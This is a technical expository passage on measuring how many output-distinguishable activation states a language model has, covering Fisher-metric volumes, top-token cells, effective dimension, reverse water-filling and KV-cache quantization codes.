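The interval length of 0.4 is exact for a Fisher–Rao threshold of 0.2 and approximate for a KL threshold of 0.02 nats. Representing the lowest interval in the table by its midpoint in Fisher length gives a KL of 0.024 nats at the edge nearest the centre, slightly above the threshold. But a representative with p = 0.0198 is within 0.02 nats of every output from p = 0 to about 0.053, so the outermost intervals can be longer than 0.4. The minimum is still eight intervals, because seven KL intervals can't cover the full range.

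Mastromatteo treats the same case as a single magnetic spin that points up or down. With 100 observations and a 1% criterion, he finds about five distinguishable models. His criterion corresponds to a tolerance of 0.046 nats, for which the formula above gives 5.2. He also points out that infinitely long ranges of the parameter fall into a single region. In his example, each such region contains every model in which one of the two directions has a probability below about 9%.

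With more tokens, the set of possible outputs is larger but still has a finite Fisher volume. For three tokens, the volume is 2π, which gives about 60 regions at τ = 0.02, or 5.9 bits.

### Counting by the top token

If only the most probable next token matters, all activations with the same top token count as one state. GPT-2 then has at most 50,257 states at any layer, or 15.6 bits, however many dimensions the activations have. Apart from exact ties, these states are equivalence classes, so their number doesn't depend on a covering or packing convention. The binary example has two such states, compared with eight intervals at τ = 0.02.

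In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) studies the geometry of these cells in the final layer. Token t has the highest logit wherever w_t·h + b_t is at least as large as the same expression for every other token, where w_t is the token's row of the unembedding matrix and b_t is its bias. Each comparison cuts the space along a flat boundary, so every cell is convex. Mabrok calls the cells Voronoi regions, which are sets of points closer to one centre than to any other. The cells fit this definition only if the rows w_t all have the same length and there are no biases. At earlier layers, the remaining computation can bend the boundaries and split a cell into several pieces.

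Some tokens may have no cell. If a token's row and bias are a weighted average of other tokens' rows and biases, its logit is always the same average of their logits, so it can never be higher than all of them. The vocabulary size is therefore an upper limit on the number of cells.

Top-token agreement caps the number of states, but it can be stricter than the KL tolerance. Suppose one activation gives the two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23, and another swaps them. The KL divergence between the outputs is 0.019 nats, so the activations are equivalent at τ = 0.02 even though they lie in different top-token cells. How often this matters depends on how close real activations come to the cell boundaries.

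### Activations near cell boundaries

Mabrok measures closeness to a boundary by the margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. A margin of 0.5 means the top token is 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up. Mabrok defines the expressibility gap as the set of activations with a margin below a threshold c, and measures its size as a share of the total Fisher volume.

In the binary example the margin is |h|. For small c, the activations with a margin below c span a Fisher length of about c, which is about c/π of the total. At c = 0.5 their exact share is 16%, compared with 5% of the range from −10 to 10 in ordinary length.

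Mabrok proves, under smoothness conditions, that the gap grows in proportion to c when c is small. The constant in the theorem is less reliable, because the proof replaces the rate at which the margin grows near a boundary with a lower bound on that rate, and counts only one side of each boundary. Neither problem affects the linear growth, but in the binary example the formula gives half the correct length.

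Mabrok tested the prediction on two sizes each of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 token positions of Wikipedia text. On a log-log plot of the gap against c, linear growth should give a slope of 1, and the measured slopes were between 0.87 and 1.12. But Mabrok measured the share of token positions, not the share of Fisher volume. Almost any distribution of margins that is roughly flat near zero would also give a slope near 1. The result is therefore weak evidence for the geometric theory, although the margins themselves are informative.

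Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, repeated the measurement on Qwen3.5-4B, using 256,577 positions of the same Wikipedia dataset. The model has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and so at most 17.9 bits of top-token states.

| | Mabrok's six models | Brett's Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin | 0.49–0.64 | 1.03 |
| Positions with a margin below 0.5 | 40–51% | 30% |
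| 5th percentile of the margin | 0.041–0.055 | 0.065 |
| 95th percentile of the margin | 1.48–1.76 | 6.15 |
| Rank correlation of margin with output entropy | −0.16 to −0.23 | −0.65 |
| Log-log slope | 0.87–1.12 | 0.91 |

Brett attributes the wider margins to the larger model. Size may be part of the reason, but the 95th percentile hardly changed with size within Mabrok's model families. A 95th percentile of 1.7 would mean that the top token is more than about 5.5 times as likely as the runner-up at only one position in 20. That seems low for models that often complete a half-finished word with near certainty, so the two papers may have computed margins differently. Both still found a substantial share of positions close to a boundary.

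Where an activation lies within its cell also strongly predicts whether the top token is correct, but a count of top-token cells leaves this out. In Brett's measurements, the top token was correct at 22% of positions with a margin below 0.5 and at 99% of those with a margin above 5.

Number formats can affect the count too. When Qwen3.5-4B ran in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding in the final multiplication reduced the 256,577 margins to 223 distinct values. Brett recomputed that multiplication in 32-bit precision and found 238,399 distinct values, so the final activations had retained finer differences that were lost in the model's 16-bit output.

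Brett also trained the model for another 200 steps with an added objective that pushes competing tokens apart, as measured by the Fisher metric. At one setting, the share of positions with a margin below 0.5 fell from 30% to 25%, and average scores on six benchmarks stayed the same. So training can move real activations away from boundaries while the vocabulary cap stays fixed. About 16,300 wrong predictions became right and 5,400 right ones became wrong, and both counts barely changed when the new objective's strength varied fourfold. Brett interprets the number of corrections as a limit on what geometry can fix, but the number could equally come from the ordinary training loss, which was the same in every run and used the same text as the evaluation.

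### Possible states and occupied states

The volume formulas don't specify which activations belong to S. If S is a box in 768 dimensions, they count every vector in it, including those that no text could produce. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so there are about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² full-length inputs, and the activations they can produce at one position hold at most about 15,992 bits at any tolerance. If the preceding text is fixed, only the token at the current position can vary, so the limit is again 50,257 activations. Researchers can test other activations in that context only by inserting them, for example by copying them from another text.

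The size of a corpus limits the count further. Mabrok's 1,800 positions can occupy at most 1,800 regions, which is 10.8 bits, and the limit for Brett's sample is 18.0 bits. To count occupied regions, we would have to cover the sampled activations themselves and see how the number of regions grows with sample size. If it is still rising steadily, the sample is too small. Even a stable number doesn't determine the average code length, which also depends on how often each region occurs.

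Even in one dimension, there can be many more possible states than occupied ones. In the binary example, suppose half the inputs give values of h between −9 and −7, and the other half between 7 and 9. Eight states are possible at τ = 0.02, but these inputs occupy only two of them. With ε = 0.1, covering the same inputs takes 20 cells.

Real activations tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output, while √det G is large at the boundaries between plateaus. The Fisher volume of a region that contains several plateaus could therefore come mostly from activations that the network rarely produces, much as the critical point dominates Mastromatteo's count. None of the studies described here measured this for a language model. Mabrok defines a Fisher volume for each token's cell but does not compute it. Brett notes that the gap measurements describe the sampled activations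 rather than the full volume.

Occupied activations may also have far fewer dimensions than the space around them. For a smooth k-dimensional surface, both formulas work with k in place of d, the surface's own volume in place of vol(S), and G restricted to directions along the surface. Mabrok estimated k from the ratio of each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours. This ratio tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions. In all six models, the estimate peaked in the middle layers at 19 to 22, although the activations had between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. With k = 20, dividing τ by four adds about 20 bits instead of 768.

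Mabrok derives a bound with the same dependence on dimension. If N tokens represent a k-dimensional set with an average squared Fisher distance of D, N must grow at least as fast as 1/D^(k/2). At k = 20, halving D therefore takes about 1,000 times as many tokens. D plays the same role here as 2τ does in the volume formula.

These estimates of k assume that activations lie close to a smooth surface, and Mabrok acknowledges that they may not. One way to check is to vary the size of the neighbourhood and see whether the estimate changes. With 1,800 activations per layer, even the nearest neighbours may be much further apart than the width of a tolerance region. A dimension of about 20 would then describe how activations spread out at that larger distance, and the number of directions within a single tolerance region could be quite different.

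## Directions that barely affect the output, and effective dimension

The volume formula for an output tolerance multiplies contributions from all d directions, through √det G. It is accurate only if the activations extend over at least one full tolerance region in every direction. In a real network, the activations don't extend that far in many directions, so the formula can give far too few states, or none.

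### Why the determinant undercounts

A single null direction makes det G zero, so the formula gives zero states for any set of activations, even though every set, however small, contains at least one. GPT-2 Small has a null direction at every layer because of its final layer normalisation.

Directions with small positive eigenvalues also lower the count, so leaving out only the zero eigenvalues doesn't solve the problem. Suppose activations with three coordinates fill a box with sides of length 2, and G is constant, with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.0001 along the three sides. If we allow a KL of τ = 0.02 nats in each direction separately, a tolerance region has half-widths √(2τ/λ) of 0.02, 0.2 and 20, so its widths are 0.04, 0.4 and 40.

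| Eigenvalue | Side ÷ width of region | States at τ = 0.02 | Cells at ε = 0.02 | Cells at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Product | 12.5 | 250 (8.0 bits) | 125,000 (16.9 bits) | 125 (7.0 bits) |

The box is only a twentieth as long as a tolerance region in the third direction, so activations that differ only in that direction count as the same. We therefore have to replace that direction's factor of 0.05 with 1, which gives 250 states. The determinant includes the factor of 0.05, so it gives 12.5 states.

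A Euclidean threshold of 0.02, applied to each coordinate, is right for the first direction but divides the other two far too finely. A threshold of 0.2 gives a total of 125, only one bit below the correct count of 250, but this is a coincidence, because it merges ten distinguishable states into one along the first direction and splits a single state into five along the third. If the box had ten directions like the third instead of one, the correct count would still be 250, but the threshold of 0.2 would give about 244 million and the determinant about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

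If G has no null directions, the determinant becomes accurate once τ is small enough. In the three-direction example, this happens at 0.00005 nats, where one tolerance region is as long as the box in the third direction. Real networks would need a much smaller tolerance. Picozzi estimates that the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of G is roughly 10⁵ to 10⁷. If activations extended equally far in every direction, the most sensitive direction would hold about 300 to 3,000 states when the least sensitive direction held one.

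The smallest eigenvalues are also the hardest to measure, and the determinant gives them as much influence as the largest. Picozzi computed steering directions, which depend on the inverse of a damped G, in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The absolute cosine similarity between the 16-bit and 32-bit directions was only 0.06 to 0.54 in tests on Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, with two contexts for each model.

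### Counting one direction at a time

The corrected count in the example follows a general rule. If the activations extend over a length Lᵢ in direction i, a tolerance region of width 2√(2τ/λᵢ) = √(8τ/λᵢ) fits Lᵢ√(λᵢ/8τ) times. The number of states is then approximately

N(τ) ≈ ∏ max(1, Lᵢ√(λᵢ/8τ)).

We can call a direction resolved if its factor is above 1, and count the resolved directions. Null directions and other unresolved ones don't add to the count, although a direction that is null in one context may matter in another. Like the determinant, and unlike a Euclidean threshold, the count doesn't change if we rescale a coordinate and undo this downstream. For example, if we divide the coordinate by 10, Lᵢ falls by a factor of 10 and √λᵢ rises by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

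The rule assumes that G is constant over the box, that the box's sides lie along the eigenvectors, and that activations fill the box. Correlations between coordinates can make the result much too high. If the first two coordinates in the example were always equal, each would still span a length of 2, so the rule would still give 250 states. But the activations would lie along a diagonal, and about 50 states would be enough.

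The tolerance also applies to each direction separately, so the total change can exceed it. An activation in the corner of one of the 250 cells is 0.02 nats from the centre in each of the first two directions, which adds up to 0.04. Keeping the total within 0.02 takes a grid of 72 by 7 cells, or 504 states (9.0 bits). That is one bit more in this example, but the difference grows with the number of resolved directions.

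### The same problem in statistical models

Jeffreys' prior depends on the same kind of determinant, so parameters that barely affect a statistical model's data can distort the prior. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cone. The cone is 50 units long in the Fisher metric, where one unit is about one standard deviation of the measurement, but it is too thin for the experiment to detect any difference across its width.

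*Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2023) analyzes a similar 26-dimensional cone with a square cross-section. Its thickness grows from zero at the tip to one unit at the other end, so its cross-sectional volume grows as the 25th power of the distance from the tip. About 94% of the prior's weight therefore falls in the last tenth of the axis, even though the experiment can't distinguish the cone from a shape of constant thickness. The total volume is 50/26, or about 1.9, although roughly 50 points along the axis are distinguishable.

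Abbott and Machta call the volume of the undetectable directions the irrelevant co-volume. It varies from place to place, so multiplying the total by a constant can't correct for it. Similarly, √det G could assign more states to one part of activation space because the unresolved directions are slightly more sensitive there, even though activations there are no easier to distinguish at the chosen tolerance.

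Jeffreys' prior can strongly bias estimates when a model has many parameters that barely affect its output. Abbott and Machta considered a mixture of radioactive elements whose total activity an observer measures at 26 times. They inferred the decay rates using models with 1 to 26 rates. Adding rates beyond about three made almost no difference to what the observer could learn from the data. But with 26 rates, Jeffreys' prior moved the estimate for one set of readings more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit. They also measured each prior's worst-case bias against an outcome, in bits. For Jeffreys' prior, this bias exceeded 500 bits in the 26-rate model and was about 28 bits in a more realistic model of an enzyme reaction with eight rate constants.

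Both papers propose mutual information as the remedy, here the average number of bits the data provide about the parameters. A parameter with no visible effect adds zero bits, whereas the logarithm of a volume goes to minus infinity as one of its sides shrinks to zero.

Mutual information depends on how likely each parameter value is to begin with, so both papers choose the prior that maximises it. For a coin tossed once, the best prior puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails. The toss then provides 1 bit of information. Under Jeffreys' prior it provides only 0.44 bits, because much of the weight lies on coins that a single toss can't tell apart. As the number of tosses grows, the best prior approaches Jeffreys' prior.

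We could apply this to activations by treating h as the parameter and tokens sampled from the model's output as the data. The number of samples would then set the resolution, as τ does. The maximum mutual information would be roughly the logarithm of the number of activations an observer could tell apart, and null directions would need no special treatment.

But it would be hard to compute, because the best prior usually consists of separate points whose positions and weights have to be found numerically. According to Abbott and Machta, earlier numerical work had handled at most two parameters. Their own largest example has 26, compared with 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. Counting the points would also overstate the number of distinguishable states, because neighbouring points overlap. In one-parameter examples, Mattingly and colleagues found that the information approaches only about three-quarters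 of the logarithm of the number of points. The maximum also describes what the activations could convey under an ideal choice of inputs, which may be far more than they convey on real text.

### Effective dimension

Effective dimension is a way to count directions without a sharp cutoff between resolved and unresolved ones. For a positive number α, it is

N_eff(α) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

A direction contributes almost 1 if its eigenvalue is far above α, ½ if its eigenvalue equals α, and 0 if its eigenvalue is 0. If activations extend over the same length L in every direction, the natural choice is α = 8τ/L², the eigenvalue at which one tolerance region is exactly as wide as the set. In the box example, α is 0.04 and the three directions contribute 0.9996, 0.96 and 0.0025. The effective dimension is therefore 1.96, close to 2, the number of directions the rule resolves.

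Effective dimension does not say how many states there are, since directions with 50 states and with 5 both contribute about 1. It does determine how quickly the count grows. To see this, we can replace max(1, n) in the counting rule with √(1 + n²), a smooth function that is close to 1 for small n and close to n for large n. The size in bits becomes

½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢ/α),

and halving τ adds about N_eff/2 bits. In the example, the smooth rule gives 255 states instead of 250, and halving τ adds 0.99 bits. The determinant formula would add 1.5 bits, half a bit for each of the three directions. Abbott and Machta define effective dimension in much the same spirit, as the rate at which the maximum mutual information grows when measurement noise shrinks.

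Like damping, using one α for all directions makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates again. We can avoid this by accounting for how far activations spread in each direction. If Σ_h is their covariance matrix, we use the eigenvalues of Σ_h G instead of those of G. Under an invertible change of coordinates A, this product becomes A Σ_h G A⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. A direction then counts only if activations vary along it and the output responds to that variation.

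*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) applies both conditions to small image classifiers. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers simplify a system by removing states that are hard to reach or have little effect on the output. Hamadouche and Hussain use the covariance of a layer's activations to measure how easily directions are reached, and the derivatives of the logits to measure how strongly the output responds to them. They then combine the two to estimate how many directions each layer needs.

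For a network with 1,024 hidden units in four layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the estimate was 277 directions in total. For a network with 4,608 hidden units, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was 1,339. New networks trained with these smaller widths were less accurate on MNIST (95.45%, down from 96.60%) and almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 (54.44%, down from 54.45%).

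The results suggest that many directions in the original networks were unnecessary for the task. But a newly trained network can learn a different representation of the images, so its accuracy doesn't show that the original used only 277 or 1,339 directions. An accuracy of 54% on CIFAR-10 is also low, so matching it is not a demanding test. Derivatives of the logits also omit the weighting by output probability that G includes.

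### Eigenvalues in language models

Picozzi measured how quickly the eigenvalues of H, the metric at the final layer, fall in language models. H equals G when the chosen layer is the last one. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank from the 2nd to the 80th, so the 40th was about half the 20th. Picozzi computed most of these spectra from the 512 most likely tokens, and a calculation with the full vocabulary gave the same pattern over those ranks.

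The 1/rank pattern does not hold across the whole spectrum. A single power law was the preferred description in fewer than 7% of combinations of model and context. In every combination, the eigenvalues eventually began to fall faster, with a median exponent of 1.73 instead of about 1. In models with 768 dimensions, this faster decline began at around rank 264 to 319. The five largest eigenvalues also accounted for a larger share of the total than the pattern predicts, at 55% on natural text compared with 32% for an exact 1/rank spectrum over 768 directions.

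The 1/rank pattern probably comes from the next-token probabilities. H is the sum over tokens a of p_a v_a v_aᵀ, where p_a is the token's probability and v_a is its row of the unembedding matrix minus the probability-weighted average row. If the vectors v_a were all perpendicular, the eigenvalues would be exactly p_a‖v_a‖². The lengths ‖v_a‖ don't vary much, so the eigenvalues would fall at about the same rate as the sorted probabilities. Those are roughly inversely proportional to rank, similar to Zipf's law for word frequencies.

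Real unembedding rows are not perpendicular, because many tokens form clusters with similar rows. Picozzi's theorem bounds how far the eigenvalues can depart from p_a‖v_a‖², but clustering makes the bounds loose. The actual eigenvalues were much closer to this prediction than the theorem guarantees, typically 0.87 times the predicted value over ranks 8 to 64.

Picozzi then tested the prediction on nine models from five other families, using 64 new contexts per model, and fixed the predictions before computing the true eigenvalues. For this test, Picozzi standardised the unembedding matrix so the eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates of the final layer. The predicted eigenvalues were typically off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23. The predicted effective dimension was off by about 3% to 5% of its maximum, or roughly 20 to 40 directions in a model with 768 dimensions. Predicting that all eigenvalues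 were equal gave errors more than six times as large.

The unembedding matrix matters less for effective dimension than for the shape of the spectrum. Across 14 models from seven families, the sorted token probabilities alone predicted effective dimension better than p_a‖v_a‖² did in every family, while p_a‖v_a‖² better predicted how quickly the eigenvalues fell. The number of directions that matter at the final layer therefore depends mainly on how widely the model spreads its probability, and should differ between contexts.

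The shape of the spectrum is less clear at earlier layers, where G also includes the Jacobian of the layers in between. Picozzi's steering experiments suggest that it is more uneven there. Using G in place of Euclidean distance reduced the unwanted change in output by an average factor of 11.8 at a quarter of the models' depth and 6.6 at three-quarters.

### Bits from a 1/rank spectrum

We can use the 1/rank pattern to illustrate how a count of states would grow. Doing so extrapolates the pattern to a hidden layer and beyond rank 80, and assumes that activations span the same length L in every direction.

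Let the k-th eigenvalue be C/k. The counting rule gives √(m/k) states along direction k, where m = L²C/(8τ), so the first m directions are resolved. Their total in bits is

½ Σ log₂(m/k) ≈ m/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72m,

with the sum running from k = 1 to m. Since m is proportional to 1/τ, halving the tolerance doubles both the number of resolved directions and, approximately, the number of bits.

Suppose 100 directions are resolved at τ = 0.02. The sum gives 70 bits, slightly below the approximation. At τ = 0.01, 200 directions are resolved and the sum gives 142 bits, so halving the tolerance adds about 72 bits. Each of the first 100 directions adds half a bit, and the newly resolved ones add another 22 bits in total. A Euclidean threshold has to shrink by a factor of √2 to match this refinement, which adds half a bit in each of 768 dimensions, or 384 bits.

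The increase of 72 bits doesn't depend much on the exact spectrum. Halving τ would add about 61 bits if the eigenvalues began to fall with an exponent of 1.73 immediately after rank 100, and about 60 if the squared extent of the activations also fell as 1/rank. In each case, 50 of the bits come from the 100 directions that were already resolved.

However, the figure of 100 resolved directions is an assumption, and no measurement described here establishes it for a hidden layer at 0.02 nats. The number of resolved directions also can't keep doubling, since there are only 768 directions. Picozzi's measurements at the final layer show this levelling off. Picozzi fitted two curves to the effective dimension in 80 cases, and the median error was 0.005 for a curve with a ceiling and 0.081 for an unlimited power law.

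The total of 70 bits is less secure than the increase. If we divide every resolved direction into a whole number of cells, the total rises to about 121 bits, because most of these directions hold between one and two states. With α set to the 100th eigenvalue, the effective dimension is about 216, more than twice the number of resolved directions, because 668 weaker directions each contribute a fraction. Picozzi shows that this excess is specific to the 1/rank case, where it grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. For a spectrum that falls faster, the ratio of effective dimension to resolved directions settles at a constant.

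Those weaker directions also affect the output. If activations are spread evenly through the box and we replace each one with the centre of its cell, the quadratic formula predicts an average KL of about 2 nats, 100 times the tolerance. About two-thirds of this is the combined effect of the 668 directions that the rule treats as holding one state each, none of which exceeds 0.02 nats alone. The 70 bits therefore correspond to a tolerance of 0.02 nats in each direction, and keeping the total change within 0.02 nats would take many more bits.

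## From counts to bits: coding activations to an output tolerance

The base-2 logarithm of a state count is the number of bits needed per state when every state's label has the same length. A code that gives frequent states shorter labels uses fewer bits on average. It can use fewer still if only the average change in output has to stay within the tolerance. Describing an activation can therefore take far fewer bits than the logarithm of the count.

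### Shorter codes for frequent states

In the binary example, eight intervals cover every possible output at τ = 0.02, so a fixed-length label takes 3 bits. Suppose real text produces activations in these intervals with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/128 and 1/128. If we label the most frequent interval 0, the next 10, the next 110 and so on, the average label is 1.98 bits long. This equals the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and no code that labels one activation at a time can have a shorter average. The entropy reaches 3 bits only if all eight intervals are equally frequent.

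We can see the size of this effect in the key–value (KV) cache of a language model. In each attention block, every token position has a key vector and a value vector. A later position computes a query vector, takes its dot product with each earlier key, and applies a softmax to these scores to get weights for averaging the values. The cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. It takes up a lot of memory when texts are long, so many researchers are trying to store it in fewer bits.

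In *D-Quant*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared fixed-length and variable-length codes for the key-value caches of two 8B models, both at 2.26 bits per number. The fixed-length code allowed 6 levels for each number in a key and 3 for each number in a value, while the variable-length code allowed 8 and 6. The researchers stored 2,048 tokens of context with each code and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions over the next 256 positions. In Qwen3-8B, it was 0.031 with the variable-length code and 0.071 with the fixed-length one, which needed another 0.23 bits per number to match it. Both codes minimised Euclidean error, so the gain came from exploiting how often each level occurs, not from knowing what affects the output.

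### Rate–distortion

Rate–distortion theory gives the fewest bits per item that any code can use while keeping the average distortion at or below D. If the distortion is the change in output, this minimum is

R(D) = min I(h; ĥ), subject to an average KL(f(h)‖f(ĥ)) of at most D.

Here ĥ is the receiver's reconstruction of the activation h, and I is the mutual information. The minimum is over all rules for choosing ĥ given h, including random ones. Codes approach R(D) by describing many activations together. Describing them one at a time usually takes somewhat more bits per activation.

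R(D) depends only on how often each output occurs, so an invertible change of coordinates leaves it the same. Misra, Goyal and Varshney (2008), in *Distributed Scalar Quantization for Computing*, point out that a sender who knows which function the receiver will apply can do no better than to compute it and send the result. For a fixed context, the sender could therefore compute f(h) and describe the next-token distribution instead of the activation.

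If a single coordinate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an error e changes the output by ½λe², then R(D) is ½ log₂(λσ²/2D) bits, or zero if 2D is larger than λσ². With λ = 4, σ = 1 and D = 0.02, R(D) is 3.3 bits, and quadrupling λ adds one bit. For a real layer, we would need the joint distribution of hundreds of coordinates, which nobody knows, so a grid is easier to analyse.

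### The best grid for a quadratic cost

Suppose G is constant, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and activations are spread evenly over a box with side length Lᵢ along eigenvector i. We divide direction i into cells of width sᵢ and replace each activation with the centre of its cell. The error in direction i is equally likely to be anywhere between −sᵢ/2 and sᵢ/2, so its mean square is sᵢ²/12. The error therefore adds λᵢsᵢ²/24 to the average KL. Identifying the cell in direction i takes log₂(Lᵢ/sᵢ) bits.

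Narrowing the cells by 1% costs the same number of bits in every direction, but it reduces the KL most in the direction that contributes most. If two directions contributed different amounts, we could narrow the cells in one, widen them in the other, and lower the total KL with no extra bits. So in the best grid every direction contributes the same amount c, which gives

sᵢ = √(24c/λᵢ).

The spacing is proportional to 1/√λᵢ, just like the half-widths of a tolerance region. If the formula gives a spacing wider than Lᵢ, the whole side fits in one cell and the direction gets no bits. It then contributes λᵢLᵢ²/24, which is less than c. Altogether,

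bits = Σ max(0, ½ log₂(λᵢLᵢ²/24c)) and average KL = Σ min(c, λᵢLᵢ²/24).

Information theorists call this allocation reverse water-filling, with c as the water level. It has the same form as the earlier rule for counting states one direction at a time, with 24c in place of 8τ. But we now choose c so that the total KL, including the contribution from directions that get no bits, meets the tolerance.

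The table applies this to the earlier box, which has sides of length 2 and eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.0001, for an average KL of 0.02 nats. The numbers of cells can be fractional.

| Eigenvalue | Spacing, best grid | Bits | Spacing, uniform grid | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 5.35 | 0.069 | 4.86 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 2.03 | 0.069 | 4.86 |
| 0.0001 | One cell | 0 | 0.069 | 4.86 |
| Total | | 7.38 | | 14.58 |

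The best grid took 9.0 bits when the KL had to stay within 0.02 nats for every activation, so constraining only the average KL saves 1.6 bits here.

Two methods for KV caches show why the choice of weights matters. *SPECTRA* (2026) uses the Euclidean version of reverse water-filling, weighting each coordinate by its variance. At an average of 1 bit per number, it keeps about 768 of the 1,024 key coordinates in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and drops those that vary least, whether or not later computation depends on them. *RDKV* (2026) weights each part of the cache by a measure of how hard it is to round, multiplied by a measure of how much attention depends on it. Deleting a token's value vector from the cache then means allocating it zero bits.

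### The penalty for a uniform grid

A Euclidean threshold corresponds to a grid with the same spacing s in all n directions. Its average KL is nλ_A s²/24, where λ_A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues. In the best grid, every λᵢsᵢ² equals 24c, so the average KL is nλ_G s_G²/24, where λ_G and s_G are the geometric means of the eigenvalues and spacings. For equal KL, s_G is larger than s by a factor of √(λ_A/λ_G). The uniform grid therefore needs

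½ log₂(λ_A/λ_G)

more bits per coordinate. For eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the means are 50.5 and 10, so the penalty is 1.17 bits per coordinate, or 2.34 bits for the pair. The first two rows of the table show the same difference.

Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) derive this penalty for rounding the weights of a language model in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*. There, λᵢ measures how strongly a layer's inputs vary along a direction of its weights. The more they vary, the more an error in that direction changes the layer's output.

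The formula applies only when every direction gets some bits. With all three eigenvalues from the table, it gives a difference of 3.64 bits per coordinate, but the true difference is 2.40 because the best grid can't give the third direction fewer than zero bits. With a null direction, the formula gives infinity.

Like the eigenvalues, the penalty depends on the choice of coordinates. Dividing the second coordinate by 10 would make the two eigenvalues equal and remove the penalty. Rescaling the coordinates before applying a uniform grid can therefore give the same result as choosing a separate spacing for each coordinate.

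In the earlier example with eigenvalues proportional to 1/rank, 70 bits left an average KL of about 2 nats. Reducing that average to 0.02 nats takes about 2,490 bits with the best grid and 3,040 with a uniform one. All 768 directions now get bits, including the 668 that the earlier rule left out. The uniform grid adds 0.71 bits per coordinate, so the total depends much more on how the tolerance applies to the sum over directions than on the grid's shape.

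Rounding one coordinate at a time isn't quite optimal either. According to Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, even the best spacing uses up to 0.25 bits per entry more than the theoretical limit when the grid is fine. They also describe an alternative in which the codebook (the list of vectors that the receiver can reconstruct) is random and has no preferred direction. The sender picks the vector that gives the lowest output error instead of the nearest one. For normally distributed data, this method uses at most 0.11 bits per entry more than reverse water-filling, and the difference vanishes as the codebook grows.

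So most of the penalty comes from choosing the nearest vector, not from the layout of the codebook. Choosing the vector with the smallest G-weighted error instead could be useful for activations, because G changes with h and the receiver can't compute it before it has h. But searching a large random codebook is impractical. Choosing by G-weighted error also brings no benefit on a grid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors, because the nearest point on such a grid already has the smallest error.

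### Sensitivity that varies from place to place

If G changes across the set of activations, the cells should be narrower where the output is more sensitive. Misra and colleagues analysed a similar problem, in which sensors send rounded measurements to a receiver that computes a function of them. When the rounding errors are small, the squared error in the function is quadratic in them, with a weight that depends on the measurement.

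For a single coordinate x with probability density p(x) and weight w(x), coded with fixed-length labels and many cells, the best number of cells per unit length is proportional to (p(x)w(x))^(1/3), so values that are frequent or sensitive get narrower cells. With variable-length labels, it is proportional to √w(x). Frequency no longer affects where the cells are placed, because the label lengths already account for it.

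For a single activation coordinate, w is G, so the best variable-length code uses cells of equal Fisher length, the same cells we used to count distinguishable activations. At fine resolution, the count and the code therefore differ only in how many bits they assign to each cell.

Misra and colleagues found that taking the function into account gives little advantage when the function is linear. In some of their other examples, the advantage grew polynomially with the number of measurements for fixed-length labels and exponentially for variable-length ones.

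They also considered "don't care" intervals, where the function is constant, so one cell is enough. Suppose 90% of activations fall in such an interval and we have 1 bit per activation on average. Telling the receiver whether an activation is in the interval takes 0.47 bits, which leaves 5.3 bits for each of the remaining 10%. Activation plateaus are only approximately flat, but a variable-length code could exploit them in the same way.

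Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so an error in a key coordinate x is multiplied by the matching query coordinate y. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Matrix Multiplication* (Ang, Kim and Pilanci, 2026) shows that the squared error in x should therefore be weighted by the average of y² among pairs with that value of x. If x and y are independent, this weight is constant and the ordinary grid is best. If they are jointly normal with a correlation above about 0.58 in magnitude, the best grid is coarser near zero than on either side, because x near zero tends to occur with y near zero.

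Ang and colleagues tested their grid on queries and keys at 8 bits per number. It gave a lower error in the attention scores than INT8, a standard evenly spaced format, in 96.5% of GPT-2 Small's attention heads. But the grid also fits the activations' bell-shaped distribution better than even spacing does, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of weighting errors by their effect on the product.

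### Description length of sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder provides a different code. The sender lists the few active features and their strengths, and the receiver adds up the features' directions, weighted by strength. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the length of this message the description length, and look for the shortest message whose loss stays below a tolerance. With L₀ active features out of D, and B bits for each strength, the length is at most L₀(B + log₂ D). They compared three codes for GPT-2.

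| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Reported bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder at layer 8 | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activation itself | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

The last figure, 13,993 bits, seems to come from multiplying by 7 where the formula adds 7. Naming one of 50,257¹²⁸ texts takes 1,999 bits, so the total should be 2,006 bits, well below the length of the direct code.

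All three figures assume B = 7. Feature strengths are never negative, so 7 bits give the same precision as an 8-bit number with a sign. Ordinary activation coordinates can be negative, so for the same precision the direct code would need 8 bits per number, or 6,144 bits in total.

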